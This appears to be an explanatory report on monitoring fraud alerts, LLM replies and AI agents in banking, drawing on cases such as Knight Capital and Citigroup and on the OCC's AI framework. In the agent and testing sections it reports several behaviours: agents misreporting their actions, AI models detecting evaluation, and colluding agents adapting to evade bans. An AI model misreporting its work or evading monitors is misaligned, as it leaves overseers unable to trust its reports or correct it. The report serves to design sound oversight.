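While U.S. Bank prevented alerts from appearing, other firms have received warnings and not acted on them. In the summer of 2012, the American broker Knight Capital installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' share orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003.

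On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's systems began sending emails that named the order router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), 97 of these emails reached a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, staff generally didn't review them, and nobody acted on them.

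When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Senior staff could see a large position building in one account, but the monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the account's $2 million limit, so they had to know it from memory. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong.

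The 97 emails may not have stood out if staff received many similar ones on an ordinary morning. But software can detect an error message that has never appeared before, or that suddenly repeats dozens of times after a new release, and turn it into a single alert for a named person. A firm can look for messages that nobody acts on by listing every automatic message its systems send and who has to act on each one. If a message is assigned only to a mailing list, probably nobody acts on it.

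### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. Its price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, close to the number the trader expected.

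A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The full list filled about 40 screens. The PRA found that 65 of the warnings reported hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft warnings. The warning about the total size of the basket was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price, it stated only that the system couldn't find the size. The trader could dismiss all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling, and did so. A last box gave the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

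The FCA traced what happened to the 349 orders in the basket.

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system didn't accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value, while the soft warnings stopped none of it. The trading algorithm was also spreading the sales over the day, which limited the damage. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended, before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders at 9:10. Several European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total.

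Two other teams could have caught the error. The first team was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its members were phoning other desks to ask why the market was falling. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the first team at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

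Citigroup already had a sign that the pop-up wasn't working. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. If traders dismiss 99% of warnings within two seconds, the pop-up no longer works as a control, and a firm can see this in the override log long before an accident happens.

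A better pop-up would have shown one line with the total value of the basket and asked the trader to type it in. A hard limit on the total would have been safer still. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the London desk added a $4 billion limit eleven days after the error.

### How well people review alerts

An alert helps only if the reviewer recognises the crime. Recall after review is the share of crimes the model flags multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer recognises. If a model flags 60% of frauds and reviewers recognise 55% of those, the bank catches 33% of frauds.

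The 55% comes from *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system. *PixSim* assumes this rate for scams in which a criminal tricks the victim into paying, and 85% for stolen accounts. It also assumes that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of genuine payments. These figures are guesses, because *PixSim* was built without data to calibrate reviewers' accuracy or review times. Banks publish very little about reviewer error, although it is central to how well alerts work.

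Although the figures are guesses, they show why analysts' verdicts are a poor measure of precision. Suppose 2,000 alerts include 100 scams, and analysts refuse 55 of the scams and 57 of the 1,900 genuine payments. Judged by their verdicts, precision is 5.6% (112 of 2,000). This is close to the true 5%, even though more than half of the payments they refused were genuine.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own better judgement, could make this worse. The most direct measurements come from outside finance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In 29 assessments, good advice led them to correct a wrong judgement. Time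 pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

More explanation from a model doesn't necessarily help people judge correctly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested fact-checking with different kinds of AI assistance. When the model was wrong, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgement were less accurate than people who had no help. An effect of that size would lower the accuracy of someone who is normally right 70% of the time to about 52%. People who saw only the model's judgement did not do significantly worse than those without help.

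*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that could depart from a fraud model's verdict and write a justification. The agent's coherent explanations encouraged misplaced confidence and weren't evidence of better judgement. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested whether consumers could find errors in credit decisions that involved an algorithm. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data the algorithm had used made wrong data harder to spot but helped people to challenge faulty logic. Consumers are not trained analysts, so a bank should test its alert screens on its own staff.

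The number of alerts also affects how carefully analysts can review them. An analyst with 60 alerts and six hours can spend six minutes on each. With 120 alerts, the analyst has to halve the time or leave half of them unread. A real crime then gets less attention, whether the extra alerts come from a badly set rule, a software fault, a busy shopping weekend or someone who wants to keep the team occupied.

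A bank can measure this effect with its existing records by comparing the share of alerts dismissed on quiet days that later turned out to be fraud with the same share for busy days. If the shares are 1% on quiet days and 3% on busy days, and the mix of alerts was similar, the workload is probably causing mistakes. A fall in the time analysts spend on each alert is another warning sign, especially towards the end of a shift.

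### The case for tuning

Removing useless alerts can therefore improve detection as well as save money. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a model tested at DNB, a Norwegian bank, that cut manual reviews by 51% while detecting 80% of suspicious cases. The value of that trade-off depends on the 20% the model missed and on suspicious cases that nobody had identified.

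Sometimes a bank has too few analysts to do anything but set a strict alert threshold. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) calculates that, in a hypothetical scenario, simple rules would raise about 533,000 alerts a day. At 20 minutes per alert, reviewing them would take nearly 30,000 analysts. A machine-learning model with a strict threshold would raise about 255 alerts a day, enough work for 12 to 14 analysts. The researchers acknowledge that the strict threshold surfaces the cases most likely to be laundering but doesn't find most of the laundering.

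Good threshold tuning starts with evidence about the alerts the bank wants to remove. Suppose a rule raised 12,000 alerts last year. The 6,000 with the highest scores led to 300 suspicious activity reports, and the other 6,000 led to three. Dropping the lower-scoring half would lose about 1% of the reports and save 2,000 hours of investigators' work. The bank can calculate this because it investigated both halves, though hurried investigators may have missed something in the lower-scoring one. After raising the threshold, the bank has to keep investigating a sample of the activity that scores below it, and the sample must be large enough to find rare suspicious cases.

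When a bank caps the number of alerts, it first decides how much work its staff can do, and that limit determines the share of crime it misses. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) uses a sounder order in its evaluation, setting a recall target first and then measuring how many alerts people would have to handle. With a risk-based threshold, the number of alerts rises when suspicious activity rises, but a cap prevents this.

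Bank of America's penalty in October 2026 shows how tuning alert thresholds can come close to capping alert volumes. According to Legal 500, the bank's validation reports repeatedly flagged how many cases below the threshold deserved reports, but its 2021 recalibration lowered risk weights overall. The bank described the aim as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of reports. Accepting some loss isn't wrong in itself, since every threshold misses something, but for most of the period the bank had no objective limit on how much it was willing to miss. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026) reports that when the bank reset the system, it found nearly 8,900 reports it had failed to file, covering about $4 billion. The bank expected the new settings to add 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more staff.

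Even a sensible threshold can produce more alerts than the staff can handle. A bank should then keep the threshold and report the backlog, because managers and examiners can count a backlog but not the alerts that a cap stopped the system from raising. A backlog can still be a serious failure, as it was at Bank of America in 2024. The bank had 200,000 alerts with no investigator assigned, according to *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026).

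Software that closes alerts automatically needs the same scrutiny as a threshold. Crowley and Priamursky describe a Bank of America system that released a payment whenever its alert matched one an analyst had already cleared, so one mistaken clearance could repeat indefinitely. The National Law Review's *The OCC’s Recent Consent Order Is a Warning for Community Banks* (2026) reports that an automated system at a savings institution in the Northeast closed a very high share of alerts it should have escalated. A bank can give each clearance an expiry date and have people investigate a random sample of the alerts that software closes.

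Thresholds also need a review date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the limit from 5% to 15%. This was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed the limit for the next two years. On the morning of the $444 billion basket, the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup restored the 5% limit four days later. The FCA concluded that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders that morning and reduced the sales.

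## Monitoring language models and AI agents in finance

Two good replies from a language model to the same customer question may share few words, so someone has to define a bad reply before anyone can count them. Fraud alerts don't have this problem, because each one is either right or wrong, even if the bank never finds out which. A bank that sends thousands of replies a day may use another model to count the bad ones. AI agents add a further problem, because an agent may write part of the record that people use to judge it.

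### Scoring written answers

Some of what a language model writes is either right or wrong. For example, a reply about an overdraft may contain an interest rate, a fee and a payment date, and a bank can use software to check each of these against its records in every reply. It takes judgement to decide whether the reply was clear or left out something the customer needed to know.

A language model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes up content, depends heavily on what counts as a hallucination. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on 1,000 examples of financial writing and had it summarise 240 passages, 80 of them from real company reports. The rate of invention was 82.5% for sums of money with a currency, 34.6% for other figures, such as growth rates, and 3.8% for unsupported claims without a figure, such as that debt had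 stayed stable. A vendor could report any of these as the model's hallucination rate.

In the same study, one measure improved partly because the summaries got worse. When Li and Liu trained Mistral-7B on 3,500 examples of the same kind, the rate of invented sums of money fell to 64.6%. But on the artificial passages, the newly trained model tended to repeat one sentence until it reached its length limit, which left less room for invented sums. Counting the important facts missing from each summary would have revealed this problem. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, so these rates don't show how current models perform.

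### Thirteen ways a metric can fail

Banks often ask their own experts to score a sample of answers. In *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (2025), Flanagan, Das and colleagues, most of whom work at the American bank BNY, describe how expert scores and automatic metrics can mislead. They list 13 failures in five groups (data, models, the scoring process, governance, and ethics and reputation), rate the probability and impact of each, and propose a remedy. Seven of the 13 relate most directly to monitoring.

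| How the metric fails | Probability | Impact | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs move away from the data used to set up the metric | High | High | Drift alarms and regular re-validation |
| The experts' idea of a good answer changes | Medium | Medium | Dated versions of the scoring guidelines |
| Scores shift between model versions and hide a decline | Medium | High | Control charts and recalibration |
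| Experts score unevenly | Medium | High | Detailed guidelines and cross-checks |
| Experts score too generously, to speed up approval | Medium | High | Blind review and rotation of reviewers |
| Experts have time for only a handful of answers | High | Medium | A checking model plus occasional expert reviews |
| Nobody has fully recorded how the metric works | High | High | A central register with an owner for each metric |

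The only other failure that Flanagan and colleagues rate high on both counts is the departure of staff who know why the bank chose a metric. If nobody remembers why an average score of 4 out of 5 was good enough, the bank will struggle to tell whether it still is. The ratings are BNY experts' judgements about the bank's own projects, and the researchers did not test the remedies.

A bank can check whether the experts' standards have changed by having them rescore last year's answers without seeing the old scores. If the average for those answers falls from 4.2 to 3.8, the experts have become stricter, and a similar fall on new answers doesn't mean that the model is worse.

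The shortage of expert time is harder to fix. If one answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, a random sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of catching such an error. For a 95% chance, the bank's experts would need to review about 3,000 answers. That workload is the main reason to use a checking model, but the list of 13 has no separate entry for the checking model's own mistakes.

### What a checking model reports

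Suppose a bank's assistant gives 10,000 answers in a month and 100 of them, or 1%, are bad. A checking model catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 90 bad answers and 495 good ones, so the measured rate of bad answers is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate.

Then the checker's catch rate falls to 50%, perhaps because the assistant has started making a kind of mistake the checker doesn't detect. The checker now flags 50 bad answers and 495 good ones, so the reported figure is 5.45%. It misses 50 bad answers instead of 10, but the monthly report shows a slight improvement. Chance alone would change the reported figure by that much in roughly one month in five.

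| What happens | Bad answers | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 90 | 495 | 5.85% |
| Catch rate falls to 50% | 100 | 50 | 495 | 5.45% |
| Catch rate falls to 50% and bad answers double | 200 | 100 | 490 | 5.90% |
| Bad answers double | 200 | 180 | 490 | 6.70% |
| Checker wrongly flags 6% of good answers | 100 | 90 | 594 | 6.84% |

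In the third row, the checker misses 100 bad answers, up from 10, but the headline figure has hardly changed. The last two rows would look much the same in a report, although the assistant has got worse in one and only the checker has got worse in the other.

The checker is still useful for finding bad answers. Under the starting assumptions, reviewers will find 90 bad answers among the 585 it flags, compared with about six among 585 chosen at random.

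### Correcting the checker's count

Let b be the true share of bad answers, s the checker's catch rate and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The checker then reports the share

r = s · b + f · (1 − b),

and rearranging gives

b = (r − f) / (s − f).

With the starting figures, b = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends an equivalent formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. It also shows how to calculate a margin of error that includes the uncertainty about s and f.

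A bank can learn s and f only from answers that people have also checked, and an old sample can be worse than none. If the catch rate s has fallen to 50% but the bank still uses 90% in the formula, it gets a corrected share of 0.53% and wrongly concludes that bad answers have almost halved. Small errors in f matter even more when bad answers are rare. With the catch rate still at 90% and f actually 5%, the corrected share is 2.2% if the bank believes f is 4%, and below zero if it believes f is 6%.

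Lee and colleagues showed that the correction still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, provided the checker's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that these rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler used the same checker on two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the gap between s and f was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other; a gap of 0 would mean the checker was guessing. In one comparison, using a single model's error rates to correct both scores made the better model look worse.

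A bank therefore needs a new human-checked sample whenever it or a vendor changes the assistant, the checker or the instructions to either. It also needs one at regular intervals, because customers can start asking new kinds of questions even when the software hasn't changed.

The sample has to be large if bad answers are rare. If 1% of answers are bad, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten bad ones. If the checker caught nine of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. By Lee and colleagues' method, the corrected share of bad answers would be 1%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. If the bank used only the human verdicts on those 1,000 answers, the margin would be 0.6 points. The correction does better when bad answers are common. If 30% of answers were bad and the checker's error rates were the same, the correction would give a smaller margin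 than the human verdicts alone.

When errors are rare, a bank can use the checker to separate flagged from unflagged answers before people review a sample of each. It might review 300 flagged and 700 unflagged answers, then weight the results by the size of each group. In this example, the margin of error falls to roughly 0.3 percentage points. As in below-threshold testing, reviewing the unflagged answers can also warn the bank that the checker is missing errors. The 700 would contain about one bad answer if the checker catches 90% of bad answers, and about four if it catches 50%.

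Banks that use another company's model as the checker may save less on human review than they hope, because the two models may make the same mistakes. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models on classifying 483 passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which come from different companies, each got 35 passages wrong, and 27 of these were the same passages. If their errors were unrelated, they would have shared only two or three. Some of the passages may have been ambiguous, and two models can get the same passage wrong in different ways. Still, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if the models' errors were unrelated.

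### Agents' reports and the bank's own records

Suppose a bank's AI agent issues refunds and reports at the end of the day that it completed 400. It may have counted a payment that failed or missed one that it sent twice. In simulations, trading agents have also sometimes misreported their actions to their managers. The bank should compare the agent's report with records that the agent can't create or change.

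In this example, the payment system's log shows 406 requests and the bank's ledger shows 403 refunds. The agent's report and the ledger differ by three refunds, less than 1%, which might be mistaken for a timing difference. Matching the refunds by reference number reveals nine errors. Three refunds in the report never went through, and six in the ledger are missing from the report. The six may be duplicates that the agent sent because the original requests were slow to return results.

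| Evidence | Who produces it | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The agent | What the agent reports doing and why | May be incomplete or false |
| System log | Software that carries out the agent's requests | What the agent requested, and when | Misses actions taken by another route |
| Ledger | The bank's accounting system | Which payments the bank made | Doesn't show whether a payment was justified |
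| External outcomes | Customers, other banks, exchanges | Whether the right person got the right amount | Often late, and many people never complain |

An agent's account of its actions is still worth keeping, because it can help an investigator find the document the agent misread, and a mismatch between the account and the ledger is a warning sign. But the bank shouldn't treat the account as proof that an action happened or that the agent acted for the reason it gave.

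Whether the other records are independent of the agent depends on its permissions. Each payment the agent makes creates a ledger entry, which is harmless if the agent can't edit or delete it. If the agent can also post corrections, the ledger is partly the agent's own report of what it did. The same is true of a log that the agent's software writes to a folder the agent controls. Logs should come from the system that receives the agent's requests, and a different team should control who can change them.

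An agent can also influence the external outcomes used to monitor it. If the agent that issues refunds also answers complaints and decides when to close them, a fall in open complaints is weak evidence that customers are satisfied. The bank could have people call a random sample of customers, including some who never complained. To check a trading agent, the bank could compare the agent's reported positions with statements from the exchange and the custodian that holds the securities.

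An agent's action can be wrong even when all the records of it agree. A refund may appear correctly in the report, log and ledger even though the customer returned nothing. Someone has to compare the refund with the order, the returned goods and the limits on the agent's authority.

The possible loss depends on how often these checks run. An agent that can send ten refunds a minute, each up to £200, can pay out £120,000 in an hour and £2.88 million in a day. If the bank reconciles only at night, it could lose almost the full daily amount before anyone notices a fault. A cap on the agent's total hourly payments would limit the loss even if reconciliation failed.

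### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' ordinary uses of AI. It covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance excluded. It sets no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

The framework has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It sorts uses of AI into four tiers and gives examples, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces.

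| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts with little or no human approval; hard to reverse; large effects | Payment agents, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts under human supervision, or strongly influences decisions | AI-assisted underwriting, handling of money-laundering alerts |
| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve; reversible | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
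| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | General questions from employees |

According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a system's tier depends on seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well people can explain its outputs, and where it came from. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal notes.

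Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that monitoring under the framework may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An average can hide such events. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in May that cost £10 each, and 20 errors in June, one of which sends £500,000 to the wrong account. The number of errors falls by 80%, but the loss rises from £1,000 to more than £500,000. A bank should report the largest error and the total loss alongside the error rate.

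According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the framework also recognises that an agent can take harmful actions while running normally in technical terms. A dashboard of uptime, response times and software errors would show no problem. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions. The framework treats activity outside an agent's approved purpose as a possible control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable", according to Crowell & Moring. The firm advises banks to consider whether they can compare an agent's logged actions with its permissions.

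The framework includes checking models as one form of testing, alongside independent challenge and red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the framework assigns no fixed controls to any tier. A bank must decide how accurate a checker needs to be, and an examiner could reasonably ask for the human-checked sample supporting that decision.

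A tool's tier also depends on whether people actually review its output. A tool that summarises documents for loan officers belongs in Tier 3 only if the officers check the summaries. According to Greenberg Traurig, the framework warns that a high volume of approvals can undermine oversight. Flanagan and colleagues cite lawsuits against the health insurers UnitedHealth and Cigna over AI-assisted claim denials. The lawsuits allege that human review sometimes took as little as 1.2 seconds per claim. A bank can get review times from its approval log, but a long review isn't necessarily careful.

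Poor monitoring alone may not lead to a formal finding. Crowell & Moring explain that, under standards in effect since 2 November 2026, the OCC and FDIC can issue a "matter requiring attention" only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. An agent that gives customers false information about fees could still put the bank in breach of consumer law.

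### What regulators asked banks in 2026

The framework followed months of questions from bank examiners. CNA reported in June 2026 that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks, during routine examinations, to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. Examiners asked whether AI tools could reach or infer data beyond their authorised limits, whether banks had "kill switches", and who had the authority to use them. They also asked whether a bank could leave a vendor after a safety breach.

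By October, regulators were asking more about agents. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking what limits banks placed on agents, how they monitored and approved agents' actions, and whether they could track and audit agents' decisions. The agencies also asked what stopped an agent from exceeding its authority and how a bank would shut it down. They questioned large, mid-size and smaller banks. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, who said the regulators were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

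Reuters reported that the security company CrowdStrike believed a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. The banks did not deploy those agents, so the case doesn't show how well a bank can monitor its own agents.

European supervisors put more weight on recovery. Reuters reported that they were asking euro-zone banks to map their use of AI, including at outside suppliers, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One source said some firms still had significant gaps.

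A bank can prepare for the question about auditing by choosing a few payments from its ledger and tracing each one back to the agent's request, the permission that allowed it and any human approval. The bank should choose from the ledger because a sample drawn from the agent's log would miss any payment the log left out.

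## Testing the monitoring itself

The best way to test a monitor is to give it cases with known answers and then look for bad cases among those it passed. A full test has five steps.

1. Write down which failure the monitor must catch, and how soon.
2. Pass known cases through the whole chain, from the data feed to the person who acts on the alert.
3. Investigate a random sample of the cases that raised no alert.
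4. Have someone outside the team recompute the reported figures from the original records.
5. Repeat the tests after every change.

### Stating the failure first

A bank can test a monitoring requirement such as "raise an alarm within seven days if the model catches fewer than half of the payments that thieves make from stolen accounts", but "detect problems with the fraud model" is too vague to test. From the specific requirement, the tester can work out what kind of fraud to insert, how large a sample has to be and when to stop waiting.

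Writing it down can expose a gap before anyone runs a test. Customers take weeks to dispute payments, so disputes would arrive too late for a seven-day deadline, and PSI would barely change. A bank that relies on those two signals has no monitor for this failure, even if both work well.

### Passing known cases through the chain

The tester can copy old confirmed frauds, change the names, dates and amounts, and send them as payments between accounts the bank owns. These payments should go through the ordinary payment system, because a case loaded straight into the monitor would skip the data feed, where Firm C lost its orders.

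Suppose the tester sends 100 such payments. The monitor receives 96 and raises alerts on 80, analysts recognise 60 of those as fraud, and the bank blocks 54 before the money leaves. A test of the model alone would show a detection rate of 83% (80 of 96), but the bank stopped only 54% of the payments. Analysts missed 20 frauds and the model missed 16, so a better model wouldn't fix the largest source of missed fraud.

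The test also needs ordinary payments, because a system that flagged everything would catch every inserted fraud. Someone has to keep a list of the test cases outside the monitored system, or those cases will end up in the fraud statistics, in the next model's training data, or in a report to the authorities.

Inserted cases lose their value if the people under test can recognise them. Analysts who notice that test payments always come from the same ten accounts will take extra care over those accounts. A language model that reviews alerts may do the same, since Rao and colleagues cite cases in which AI models detected that someone was evaluating them. A bank can vary the accounts and timing, and compare review times. If analysts spend 15 minutes on test cases and six on similar real ones, they have probably spotted the test.

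### Supervisors' tests of sanctions screening

Most of the published evidence on inserted cases comes from sanctions screening, in which a firm compares its customers and payments with official lists of people and companies whose assets it must freeze. Real matches are too rare to show whether the screening works, since a firm that finds none may have no sanctioned clients or may have a broken system. In the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 95% of the firms that screened had found no true match among their clients since 2022.

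Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial supervisor, published the most detailed test in *In-depth analysis of banks' systems for sanctions screening* (2024). The supervisor gave 19 banks 5,000 names from the UN and EU sanctions lists, some exactly as listed and some altered, to run through their systems.

| Share of names found | As listed | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Customer screening, average | 86.3% | 63.9% |
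| Customer screening, median | 99.3% | 73.4% |
| Payment screening, average | 96.1% | 88.4% |
| Payment screening, median | 98.2% | 92.4% |

The median detection rate for unaltered names is far above the average because most systems found nearly all of them and a few did very badly. For altered names, detection rates among customer-screening systems ranged from 5.0% to 96.1%. Three payment-screening systems missed all seven identifier codes for sanctioned banks that Finansinspektionen included in the test.

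Four of the weakest banks used the same customer-screening system and called the results unfair. Their system could screen a name only after staff had registered it as a customer, and the test file didn't separate first names from last names. They have a point, since results from test cases in an unusual format partly reflect how well the system handles that format. The supervisor replied that a system that can't handle data structured like the official lists also poses a risk.

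The Swedish test also included 200 names that were on no sanctions list. On average, customer screening wrongly flagged 4.9% of them. One bank flagged 51.5%, because it had left other lists switched on.

Finland's supervisor, FIN-FSA (2026), tested the screening systems of 17 firms. It judged that only seven firms did well on altered names in customer screening, and only five in payment screening. Eight firms detected names on Finland's national asset-freezing list poorly or not at all. The test contained only nine of those names, so a system could miss them all and still get a good overall score. Firms that had outsourced the maintenance of their systems did worse than the others.

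In the British tests, 90% of alerts identified the right party when names matched exactly, and 75% did when the spelling varied slightly. The FCA's figures are shares of alerts rather than of names found, so they may not be comparable with Sweden's. Its list of reasons why systems missed names is probably more useful to a bank. Some systems excluded one-word names by default. In others, an honorific lowered the match score below the alert threshold, or a long name exceeded a character limit and raised no alert. Several firms had to ask their vendor to explain the failures.

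In 2022 the Dutch central bank (DNB) tested 31 banks and payment institutions, and two-thirds did satisfactorily, according to its *Sanctions Act examinations*. An official quoted in Dutch News' *Dutch banks not doing enough to track down Russian assets* (2023) said that the worst performer scored 24% on spelling variants. DNB also found that many institutions trusted their vendors' systems without even spot-checking them. A second test, in 2025, covered 59 institutions, 15 of which had to make repairs. Banks and payment institutions had clearly improved, according to DNB's *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2026* (2026).

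British scores also rose as the testing went on. The systems may have improved overall, or firms may have learned what the tests contain. A supervisor could check by including kinds of alteration that no firm has seen. If scores rise only on the familiar kinds, the firms have tuned their systems to the test.

All these tests measured software, and the Swedish and Finnish ones ran in test environments without real customers. A high score in those two doesn't show that the live system has the same settings or that an analyst would act on the alert.

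### New patterns and opponents who adapt

An inserted test case can show only that the monitor catches a pattern the tester already knew about. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* reports how much worse detection gets on unfamiliar patterns. The Hub, a technology unit of the Bank for International Settlements, worked with the Bank of England to simulate 1.8 million bank accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types. They trained models on seven types and hid the other three. When each model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest, the simulated banks' models found 52% of the illicit accounts in the familiar types and 33% in the hidden ones.

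The simulated launderers didn't react to being caught, though, while real ones can keep trying. If a screening system catches 75% of altered names and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five alterations has a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of getting at least one through. The chance will be lower if the alterations resemble each other or if the first failure leads to an investigation.

Few published tests involve testers who change tactics after seeing what the monitor caught. One search of research preprints posted since January 2025 and one web search for supervisors' tests of transaction monitoring found no supervisory exercise of this kind. Two searches could easily have missed one, and banks may run such exercises privately.

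The preprint *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) simulated a social platform with 100 harmless AI agents and ten malicious ones that worked together on financial fraud. In each of five rounds, the platform banned a fifth of the malicious agents, and the rest studied what their banned accomplices had posted and adjusted. Average recall fell from about 90% to about 75%. The platform banned no harmless agents, but with only 100 of them, the true rate of wrongful bans could be as high as about 3%. The agents posted messages and didn't face a bank's payment controls, so recall may not fall by the same amount at a bank.

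The FCA has built synthetic data for testing money-laundering detection. *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project added known laundering patterns, such as money that returns to its starting point through intermediaries, to anonymised bank data and then generated artificial data from the result. The method creates transactions independently of one another, so it does not reproduce behaviour over time well. Gosland and colleagues warn that firms could tune their systems to the planted patterns without improving detection in general, or could mistake quirks of the artificial data for signs of crime. The FCA scheduled a trial with outside firms from 13 May to 8 July 2026 (Wiles, *FCA launches synthetic data AML solution tech sprint*), but the results do not appear to be public.

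### Sampling cases that raised no alert

Random sampling can find kinds of crime that nobody thought to insert. Its weakness is that crime is rare. If a share p of unflagged payments is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include no bad payment is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Any higher rate of bad payments would have produced a clean sample less than one time in 20.

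| Reviews, all clean | Upper bound on bad payments | Bad payments this allows in a million | Work at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 300 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 3,000 hours |

Finding no fraud in a sample of 300 unflagged payments is weak evidence that the model misses almost none, though a manager may draw that conclusion. In the running example, the model misses 400 frauds among 998,000 unflagged payments, and a sample of 300 would contain no fraud 89% of the time. If the number of missed frauds doubled, the sample would still contain none 79% of the time.

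Small samples work well for detecting large problems. About half of the cases in U.S. Bank's abandoned tests needed a report, and at that rate the chance that ten cases in a row would need no report is about one in a thousand.

Estimating recall takes far more work than finding a large problem. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) gives the variance of an estimate from N randomly chosen cases as

R(1 − R) / (N · ε),

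where R is the true recall and ε is the share of all cases that are bad. With a recall of 60% and one fraud per thousand payments, a margin of five percentage points would require labels for about 370,000 payments.

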